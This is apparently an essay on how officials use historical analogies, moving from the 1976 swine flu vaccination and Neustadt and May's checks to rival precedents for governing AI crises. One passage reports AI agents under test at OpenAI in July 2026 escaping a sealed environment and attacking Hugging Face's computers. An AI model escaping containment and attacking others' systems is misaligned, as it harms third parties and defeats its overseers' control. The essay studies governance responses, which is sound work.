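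Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had tried to separate making the vaccine from using it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a reporter who was there, he asked at what point in the preparations and in the progress of the disease the government should stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while flu takes hold in days and air travellers could carry it across the country. Alexander thought people would move fast once the threat was real, so if the disease reached Denver, doctors could still immunise people in Seattle.

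Ford met eminent scientists at the White House on 24 March. Alexander was not there because those who drew up the list had not proposed him. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to express doubts in private. Nobody came, though one scientist later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

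Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, and no swine flu pandemic came. By the time they stopped, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any previous flu season, and doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean 400 to 450 people in all.

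Sencer later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, which argues that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed its small risk. That is true, but it supports Alexander's case for waiting to see whether the virus spread. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had pressed for vaccination in March, still rejected stockpiling and said his position rested on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation. He and Sencer had a fair point that a stockpile might have been too late against a fast-moving pandemic. But Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for deciding more than they had to and for failing to prepare to reconsider, not for responding to Fort Dix.

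### The checks, step by step

Neustadt and May called their checks "mini-methods" and hoped that government staff would use them routinely. Each is a short written exercise that staff complete before discussing options. Summaries of the book list the checks in slightly different orders. The answers in the table are illustrations, limited to what officials could have known at the time.

| Check | Korea, 1950 | Swine flu, March 1976 |
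|---|---|---|
| List what is known, unclear and presumed | Known: the North has invaded. Unclear: what China will do. Presumed: other attacks will follow if this one succeeds | Known: 13 cases in one camp. Unclear: whether the virus will spread or kill. Presumed: a new strain leads to a pandemic |
| List likenesses and differences | Like the 1930s: an open attack, a weaker victim, a new world body on trial. Unlike: a divided country, a Soviet atomic bomb, American troops nearby in Japan | Like 1918: a related virus, sick young soldiers, no immunity under 50. Unlike: antibiotics, a vaccine, no spread beyond the camp |
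| Ask "What's the story?" | Why did we think Korea was not worth a war? | What did this virus do after 1918? |
| Draw a time-line | The border had existed since 1945 | Vaccine came too late in 1957 and 1968 |
| Quote betting odds | That China stays out if we go north | That the virus spreads and, separately, that it is as deadly as in 1918 |
| Ask what new fact would change your mind | Chinese troops gathering at the border | No new cases by an agreed date |

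Listing what is known, unclear and presumed lets staff describe the present before anyone compares it with the past, and shows officials which of their beliefs rest on evidence. In 1976 the belief that new flu strains lead to pandemics rested on very few cases, and one adviser summed up the committee's reasoning by saying that a new strain had always led to a pandemic before.

Once someone suggests an analogy, staff write down its likenesses and differences. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's rule of thumb that staff should discuss the matter further unless they can name at least three of each. The rule makes supporters of an analogy look for differences and its opponents look for likenesses. The number three is arbitrary, and the rule does not help staff decide which points matter most. For example, the absence of any spread beyond Fort Dix mattered more than several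 resemblances to 1918.

Neustadt and May's "Goldberg Rule" is to ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?" People who ask for the story learn how the issue arose, and may discover that the problem is old or belongs to someone else. A time-line serves the same purpose. Staff start it as far back as is useful, mark the main changes and political disputes, and answer a journalist's questions of who, what, when and where before how and why.

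President Carter's staff could have used a time-line in the summer of 1979, when a senator reported rumours of Soviet combat troops in Cuba and satellite photographs confirmed that a Soviet unit was there. Senator Frank Church, who was facing a difficult re-election, demanded its immediate withdrawal, and opponents of SALT II, the arms treaty that Carter had just signed with Moscow, used the affair against it. The administration then learned that the unit had almost certainly been there since 1962 and that its presence broke no agreement. Intelligence agencies had forgotten about it, and nobody had asked the officials of 1962, such as Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, when the troops had arrived. A phone call could have answered the question and saved Carter months. The Senate still had not approved the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and Carter withdrew it from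 consideration, though he might have lost it anyway.

Betting odds help because people can agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. A committee member who put the chance of spread at 2 per cent and one who put it at 20 could both call a pandemic "possible". If they had stated their odds, they would have had to explain the difference, and Sencer would have found it harder to turn their view into a "strong possibility". For the last check, which Neustadt and May named "Alexander's question", officials decide in advance which new fact would make them change course, so that they know what to look for.

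Staff also use time-lines to trace the careers of the people and the histories of the organisations they must deal with. Neustadt and May called this "placement". Johnson excelled at it, yet he could not understand why Martin Luther King opposed the Vietnam War. The bare facts of King's life did not show what segregation had meant to him.

### Do the checks work?

The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. Neustadt and May thought that Kennedy's group used unusually few analogies and examined the ones it did use. Readers of the book disagree about what this scrutiny achieved. Donato writes that Pearl Harbor persuaded Kennedy against a sudden air strike, while Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, says the group promptly dismissed the comparison. The tapes that Tierney studied support Donato. The group also made the kind of mistake that a time-line prevents. According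 to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of the book, Kennedy said that the Soviet missiles were just as if the United States had begun putting missiles in Turkey, and Bundy replied, "Well we did, Mr. President."

The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders can examine analogies carefully under pressure, but not that written checks would make them do so. Kennedy had a week of secrecy in which to think, and the failure at the Bay of Pigs had made him wary of quick advice. Garzon also cites a 1987 review by the political scientist Margaret Wyszomirski, who objected that Neustadt and May did not compare their cases systematically. Neustadt and May knew how every case had ended, so they could see which likenesses and differences mattered, while officials have to judge this before they know the outcome.

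The swine flu decision is a better test, because some officials tried something close to the checks. They failed to reach anyone who would give them a different answer. The budget office sent Ford a list of the programme's uncertainties, but its staff had too little contact with the government's scientists to learn of Alexander's worry. Neustadt and Fineberg call the list "not a very arresting" one, and Cooper dealt with it quickly. A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, asked whether the government could order the vaccine at once and choose how to distribute it later. Someone at the health department told him that jet travel made this impossible, and he did not argue. Ford asked for dissent and got none.

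Writing the lists need not take long. A one-page guide to the checks from NASA's history office, *Uses of History in Decision-Making*, claims that even busy decision-makers can benefit from thinking briefly in historical terms. Finding out what belongs on the lists can take much longer, especially when the facts are in old files or remembered by people who have left the government. Officials in 1976 had two weeks between the committee's meeting and Ford's announcement, enough time to ask more of the scientists for their odds. Truman had only days in June 1950, but he had weeks to think about the war's aim.

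Evidence that governments use the checks is thin. The NASA guide shows that someone at the agency thought them worth passing on, but not that anyone there applied them to a decision. According to the reader's summary, former students surveyed by Neustadt and May rated placing organisations as the most useful method, ahead of the checks on analogies. A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2020) remembers the swine flu affair as perhaps the most memorable case in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, so the teaching left an impression on at least some students. Donato, an army reserve captain and historian, notes that the checks resemble parts of the US Army's planning process and some techniques that intelligence analysts use. But he asks the government to build them into its official procedures, which suggests that it has not done so, and he thinks that the scrutiny of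 Kennedy's day has faded.

Officials kept making the same mistake after the book came out. In 1998, twelve years later, the Clinton administration faced unrest in Kosovo and was determined not to repeat its mistakes in Bosnia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) argues that the two cases were alike on the surface, and that the administration ignored differences that proved just as important.

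Khong is pessimistic about correcting such errors. He thinks leaders cannot do without analogies but cling to them against contrary evidence, and that the biases responsible are too deep for much improvement. The Vietnam decisions support him, since Ball's account of how Vietnam differed from Korea did not change them. Bundy's memorandum on the French war listed likenesses and differences, but it was one-sided because he was defending a policy. May's rule of three would have called for more discussion of the memorandum, but Bundy could have avoided that by adding a few trivial likenesses.

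Defenders of the checks accept that the checks will not cure the problem. The historian Joseph Stieb had warned policymakers against drawing too many lessons from history. Donato replies that leaders have only the past to tell them what works, so they should learn to use it more precisely. The Strategist likewise argues that policymakers will use analogies whatever historians advise, and that they often think more productively when they compare several past events instead of fixating on one. Neustadt and May promised only marginal improvement. That is a reasonable standard, but it makes their claim difficult to test, because a small improvement is hard to detect in a handful of crises.

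Donato's own examples show that Alexander's question is more likely to help than a list of differences. He suggests that listing the differences between Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 might have shown why tactics that had succeeded in Iraq would work less well in Afghanistan, but he was writing 15 years later, when the outcome was known. He applied Alexander's question to a war still under way, proposing in February 2024 that if Ukraine could not greatly increase its arms production in the coming months, its supporters might need to reconsider when to negotiate. Others could check that condition later, whatever they thought of the war.

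Alexander's question is also the best reply to Khong, because officials can answer it before they have a policy to defend. In March 1976 the committee could have agreed that injections would begin only if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix. Some members would have objected that waiting could lead to deaths, and they would have had to estimate how many and how likely they were. When vaccination began in October, more than seven months after the CDC identified the virus, nobody had found a case of the strain outside Fort Dix.

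## Which past events are offered as models for an AI crisis?

Governments have little experience of AI crises, so people who want to prepare for one borrow precedents from other fields. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and "at least fifty other things". Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, catalogued such comparisons in 2023. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission as examples from Maas's work.

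Few of these comparisons are decision templates. Someone who compares AI with fire means that it is useful and dangerous, but isn't proposing a response. A call for an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI is more specific, because the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear facilities and so provides a model for an agency, its staff and their powers.

In 2024 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, compared how governments had dealt with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Hatz cites his work on one of the main differences, that private companies dominate AI whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. She also cites his caution against overstating what such cases can teach.

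The eight precedents below do come with a remedy. They differ most over who should be in charge.

| Precedent | What the problem is | Who should act | What remedy follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Rival states are building something that could destroy them all | Leaders of the main powers | Treaties that set limits, with ways of checking them | Private companies, and harm that no state intended |
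| The IAEA | States could divert a useful technology to weapons | An international agency | Declarations, accounting and inspection | Software, which people can copy without leaving a gap in the accounts |
| Pandemic response | Harm crosses borders faster than officials can confirm it | Public agencies and emergency officials | Early warning, shared reports, stockpiles and containment | Opponents who plan and adapt |
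| The Manhattan Project | A rival may get a decisive weapon first | One national government and its scientists | Money, talent, secrecy and speed | Private ownership, and the chance that the rival is not racing |
| Air-accident investigation | Failures recur until someone finds the cause | Independent investigators | Compulsory reports, published findings and repairs to every similar aircraft | Deliberate misuse, and a first accident too large to learn from |
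| Drug licensing | Buyers cannot judge the dangers of a product | A regulator, before sale | Trials, then permission to sell for stated uses | Products with countless uses |
| Bank supervision after 2008 | A few connected firms take risks that everyone bears | Central banks and financial regulators | Reserves, stress tests, resident examiners and plans for failure | Harm that money cannot absorb |
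| The attacks of September 2001 | Enemies strike after agencies miss the warnings | The president and the security services | Emergency powers, surveillance and military action | Accidents, and powers that outlast the emergency |

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Someone who thinks of air accidents would send independent engineers to find the cause and publish it. Someone who thinks of the September 2001 attacks would give the case to the security services, who would probably keep their findings secret. Someone who thinks of drug licensing would ask who had allowed the test. Each response is defensible, but the choice of precedent determines who gets the evidence, and that choice is made before anyone has examined it.

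### What researchers take from nuclear history

Nuclear precedents dominate the proposals that deal with catastrophic risk and international security. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She used two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then checked reference lists. She excluded works that did not study a nuclear case or theory closely, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI. She sorted the remaining 43 by the problem they address.

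Some researchers study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the early 1950s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the technology. Much of this work concerns secrecy. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and Katja Grace finds that he had limited success at best. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb programme. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they have a powerful system, because their rivals would be too close behind to leave them time.

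A second group deals with rivalry between states. Its members mostly reject the phrase "arms race", since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they still draw on arms race theory. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combine it with the economics of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Competition in the model is also especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched.

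The works on international institutions mostly discuss the IAEA, and most of them stress that it would fit AI badly. Many prefer to combine functions from several existing bodies. The most recent works, on domestic regulation, look at nuclear power stations instead of bombs. They propose that developers must show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, and that the law should assign liability for a disaster beforehand, as it does for nuclear operators. Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic".

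Critics often dismiss nuclear comparisons because AI is so different. Hatz replies that researchers use them for at least three purposes that do not require a close likeness:

- They borrow vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by being able to sabotage the necessary infrastructure.
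- They look for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. It failed, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.
- They widen the range of options. Because statesmen once seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb, researchers can propose something equally drastic for AI without seeming foolish.

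This is a good answer to critics who think an analogy is useful only if someone can copy the old policy. But Hatz included only works that studied a nuclear case and recommended something, so her search was more likely to find researchers who thought the comparison worthwhile. The warnings are also less secure than they look, because explanations of the Baruch Plan's failure differ. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute it mainly to Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If the terms were the problem, a fairer offer might work for AI, but if the Cold War was the problem, perhaps no offer would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that they have only one case.

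Researchers also have months to add such caveats. Gilovich's students had only a few minutes with an invented crisis, and they seem to have taken a remedy from the Second World War rather than a vocabulary or a warning.

### The Manhattan Project as an argument for and against racing

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons also quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, which combines the resources of the Energy Department and technology companies. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*,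 the order describes its task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

The usual lesson of the Manhattan Project is that a democracy should get a decisive technology before its enemies do. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists draws nearly the opposite lesson. American scientists urged the government to build a bomb because they feared a German one, but no other state had a serious programme during the war. The project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and the Soviet Union used secrets stolen from it to build its own bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. On this reading, the United States had no real competitor, and by building the bomb it started the arms race it feared. An article in Common Dreams applies the lesson to AI and calls it an illusion that safety lies in outpacing rivals.

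Both versions rely on true facts, but they judge the project at different dates. In 1942 the Americans knew little about German research, and even the Bulletin article says the scientists were "surely right" to urge haste. By 1945 Germany had lost the war without coming close to a bomb. Whether to hurry or hold back depends on whether a rival is really racing, and the Manhattan Project is no evidence about China today. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, thinks the United States and China are in such a race, although he wants it to lead to arms control. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities. Neustadt and May would have listed whether China is racing as "unclear" before considering any analogy to the Manhattan Project.

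Supporters of a large programme also disagree about why the Manhattan Project succeeded. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is doing better than the United States at both. An article in the South China Morning Post stresses ownership, noting that companies such as DuPont worked on the bomb but the state was in control. Under the Genesis Mission, the article says, the American government has become "a mere tenant".

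Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons give a false picture of who controls AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a largely personal decision to release a model that may eventually harm millions. She thinks the resemblance is useful because it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors. Bombs also do their damage directly, while much of the harm from a released model would come later, from how people used it.

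Her other main contrast concerns "surety", the US Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments keep their weapons under military guard and build in systems to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their products quickly and widely. Someone who thinks of AI development as a new Manhattan Project may therefore imagine that winning the race would put the technology safely in the government's hands, as the bomb was in 1945, but the winner would be a company with customers.

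Gibbons introduces the Manhattan Project through the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Late in life, Einstein called signing it his biggest regret. Gibbons mostly recommends slowing AI down so that the government has time to deal with its dangers. Companies may have to delay releasing more capable models and accept strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves. She also writes that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, and she doubts whether anyone can provide it. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder uses the comparison less hesitantly, to argue for controlling AI like nuclear technology now.

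### Crashes, medicines, banks and terrorism

After an air crash, investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer recover the wreckage, establish the cause and publish recommendations. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes pilots and engineers readier to admit mistakes. Ortega, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, wants similar reporting and investigation for AI, and suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The main weakness of the comparison is that AI companies replace their leading models within months, whereas airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so finding the cause of one crash can protect passengers on thousands of later flights. Investigators can also often trace a crash to a particular part or decision, which nobody can yet do reliably inside a large AI model.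 According to Daalder, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the most powerful systems may soon stop resembling aeroplanes, which inspection and engineering standards can make safe, and start to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

Drug licensing requires the maker to prove that a product is safe. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and in 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested a similar safety review to a Senate subcommittee. Hatz also finds researchers who draw on pharmaceutical regulation alongside nuclear safety. But a drug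 has a fixed composition and a short list of approved uses, while people use one AI model for thousands of purposes that its maker never tested. A licence to sell would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Drug regulators supervise trials too, so a faithful copy of the system would cover testing, but people who call for an "FDA for AI" are usually thinking of release.

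The banking precedent begins with the financial crisis of 2008, when governments rescued large banks for fear that their failure would bring down the rest of the economy. Regulators then made banks hold more capital, tested whether they could survive a severe recession, and required the largest to plan for their own orderly collapse. Some large American banks have government examiners permanently on site, which resembles the continuous access Amodei offered outside auditors in September 2026. Hatz mentions financial standard-setters among the models for international AI institutions, and in 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", drawing on bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which the leading economies had set up in 2009. Banking fits AI better than nuclear precedents do in one respect, because it involves a small number of private firms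 whose mistakes harm other people. The comparison is weaker on the kind of harm involved, since a bank with enough capital can absorb its losses, but no financial reserve could undo the harm if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus.

Few people openly propose September 2001 as a model for AI. None of the non-nuclear precedents that Hatz mentions is a terrorist attack. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt came close in February 2025, when he told the BBC that he worried about an "Osama bin Laden scenario" in which someone used AI to harm innocent people. The precedent matters more for what officials might do after an AI attack than for what anyone recommends now. Within a week of the 2001 attacks Congress authorised the president to use force, and within seven weeks it had expanded the government's surveillance powers. Two decades later, presidents were still relying on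 the authorisation in countries that had played no part in the attacks. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that AI has not yet had a moment that turns fear into political action, as the use of the atomic bomb did in 1945, and that the world cannot wait for one. The American response in 2001 is another reason not to wait, because legislators who write rules in the weeks after an attack have little time to consider what else the rules will allow.

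### Why the name travels faster than the design

In 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that he and others at OpenAI have also called for something on the scale of the IAEA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power stations and can close them, while the IAEA inspects facilities under agreements with governments and cannot close them. Someone could therefore support "nuclear-style regulation" of AI without knowing which kind of body is meant.

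Vagueness of this kind helps a proposal spread. Governments that would disagree about a new inspectorate's powers can all welcome "an IAEA for AI" because each can picture the version it prefers. Supporters can also point to the existing IAEA if someone objects that no such body could exist. The phrase is short enough for a headline and easy for officials to remember. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review conclude instead that AI needs a mixture of functions from the IAEA, aviation bodies, climate panels and others. That may well be the better answer, but it takes longer to explain.

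People often name new policy proposals after older programs and treaties. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan to combine domestic regulation, shared benefits and limits on the sale of AI hardware, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Emery-Xu and colleagues call their proposal "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A label can also help a proposal succeed without referring to a precedent. Samm Sacks of the research institute New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

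An analogy's advantage is probably speed more than persuasive force, since the Munich analogy did no better than expert advice in the survey by Blair and colleagues. In the opening hours of a crisis, experts may not have an argument ready, so familiarity matters a good deal. Amodei recommends a history of the making of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard, according to Minval Politika, so he and his staff would probably think of 1939 before they thought of the licensing of medicines.

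### Tooze's objection

The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization*, an essay of 3 October 2026, objects that historical analogies are usually comforting. People facing uncertainty turn to history and find a story whose ending they already know, even if they do not mention it. For example, they know that fascism lost and that the West won the Cold War. People also talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tooze doubts that they would use such stories so lightly if the endings were nightmares.

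Tooze also thinks the Manhattan Project is the wrong analogy, because private wealth and debt drive AI development. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, he adds that the leading figures today are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their position, a suspicion Einstein did not have to overcome when he warned Roosevelt.

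Tooze concedes that a consoling story can be a good rallying cry and that there is nothing wrong with summoning allies to a battle they might win. But he thinks that people who are consoled will underestimate the danger and, above all, how new it is.

A stronger reply is that many analogies do not console. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos and in 1953 compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth finds this too optimistic for AI, because rivals who face each other repeatedly can settle into a stable stand-off. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes the opposite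 complaint to Tooze's, warning that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

Most of the analogies that influenced earlier crises, including Munich, Pearl Harbor and the influenza of 1918, also alarmed the officials who thought of them. But Eden was frightened of Nasser and still confident that he knew what to do about him. If Tooze objects to the comfort of having a remedy, and not only to the comfort of a happy ending, his objection applies to Munich as much as to the Manhattan Project. It applies much less to Kluth's metaphors, since a room full of petrol suggests no policy beyond not striking a match.

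A frightening analogy also does not remove the financial obstacle to a pause. If investors have staked so much on AI that a pause would cause a crash, a government considering a pause would face a financial risk that Roosevelt did not. Of the eight precedents in the table, only bank supervision grew out of a crisis in which governments thought they had to keep an industry from failing, and in 2008 they rescued the banks before reforming them.

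## What remedies come with the nuclear arms control analogy?

Someone who treats an AI crisis as a nuclear arms control problem assumes that two rival states are building the dangerous technology, that both fear the same disaster, and that each can count what the other has. All of this was roughly true of the United States and the Soviet Union from the 1960s. Either could destroy the other, and missile silos are large enough to photograph from space. The two countries also had nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia still hold about 87 per cent, according to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, an October 2026 report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ.

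These assumptions fit AI less well. The United States and China lead, but private companies build most of the models. The shared fear is also less certain. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. A state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no comparable reason for restraint.

"Arms control for AI" can also mean several things, because current proposals borrow from different stages of Cold War arms control. Between 1963 and 1987, the superpowers' agreements went from setting up a direct line between their capitals to having inspectors live outside each other's missile factories.

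### From the missile crisis to the end of New START

During the Cuban missile crisis, formal letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had some of his read on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, a teleprinter link rather than the red telephone of popular legend. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Washington used it, among other things, to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship.

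Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted to stop nuclear tests. Daley writes that by early 1963, the number of on-site inspections allowed each year summed up their disagreement over a complete ban. Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven, though they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection would give the inspectors a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and no expert had calculated that either was enough.

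The two sides never closed the gap. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. The Soviet Union went on testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against them, on the theory that neither side would attack if it could not stop the retaliation. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the Soviets rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side checked the other by satellite. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and the launcher freeze did not limit warheads. The United States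 had already begun fitting missiles with several warheads each, the Soviet Union did the same within a few years, and both countries' stocks of long-range warheads grew.

In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missile and let each side inspect the other's sites. Each side could station thirty monitors beside a missile factory in the other country to check anything leaving it that was large enough to hide a forbidden missile. Inspectors mostly counted and measured, often with tape measures, which they could have done in 1972. The main change was in Soviet politics, where Gorbachev now wanted an agreement enough to let foreign inspectors in.

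| Year | Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Direct line | Nothing | No check needed |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Distant sensors |
| 1972 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Launchers for long-range missiles, and missile defences | Satellites |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspectors and monitors at factories |
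| 1991 | START I | Long-range missiles and bombers, and their warheads | Satellites, inspectors and monitors at factories |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | No method of its own |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, and inspectors who counted the warheads on chosen missiles |

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep the warhead limit for another year and, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, says Washington never replied. The Trump administration wants any new agreement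 to include China, and Moscow wants to discuss British and French weapons.

Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement falls far short of a numerical limit that inspectors could check. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

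Eoin McNamara noted in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) that people were turning to arms control as a model for AI just as its treaties were collapsing. The United States and Russia still have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, which suggests the limits had some effect, but the collapse shows that limits last only as long as both governments want them.

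### What the same steps would require for AI

A direct channel is the easiest remedy to copy, and in September 2026 Washington announced one with Beijing for AI incidents. Each government has to name someone with the authority to answer, agree on which events to report, and believe what it hears. For AI, it also has to know what its companies are doing. In 1962 the missiles belonged to the governments whose leaders were exchanging letters. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, the White House might first hear of it from Beijing and be unable to reply usefully until the company explained what happened. An AI channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report quickly.

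An AI treaty must specify what it limits. Baker's examples include a rule that developers must stop training a model once it reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattack on an objective test. This rule would address the danger directly, but outsiders cannot see a model's skill, and armed forces want the skills the rule would forbid. A limit on the computation used in training is easier to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. But computation is a proxy for danger, as launchers were in 1972. As developers learn to get more from the same chips, a fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models, so Baker thinks the parties should keep updating it.

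Daley considers a weaker bargain in which, for example, the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips, and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be surprised into mobilising in a hurry. The bargain suits states that expect to stay roughly level. A state that thinks its lead could become permanent would be giving up part of its advantage, and Daley does not claim to show that the two countries would accept the deal.

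Even this arrangement would need national laws requiring laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

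### Which lessons of inspection carry over?

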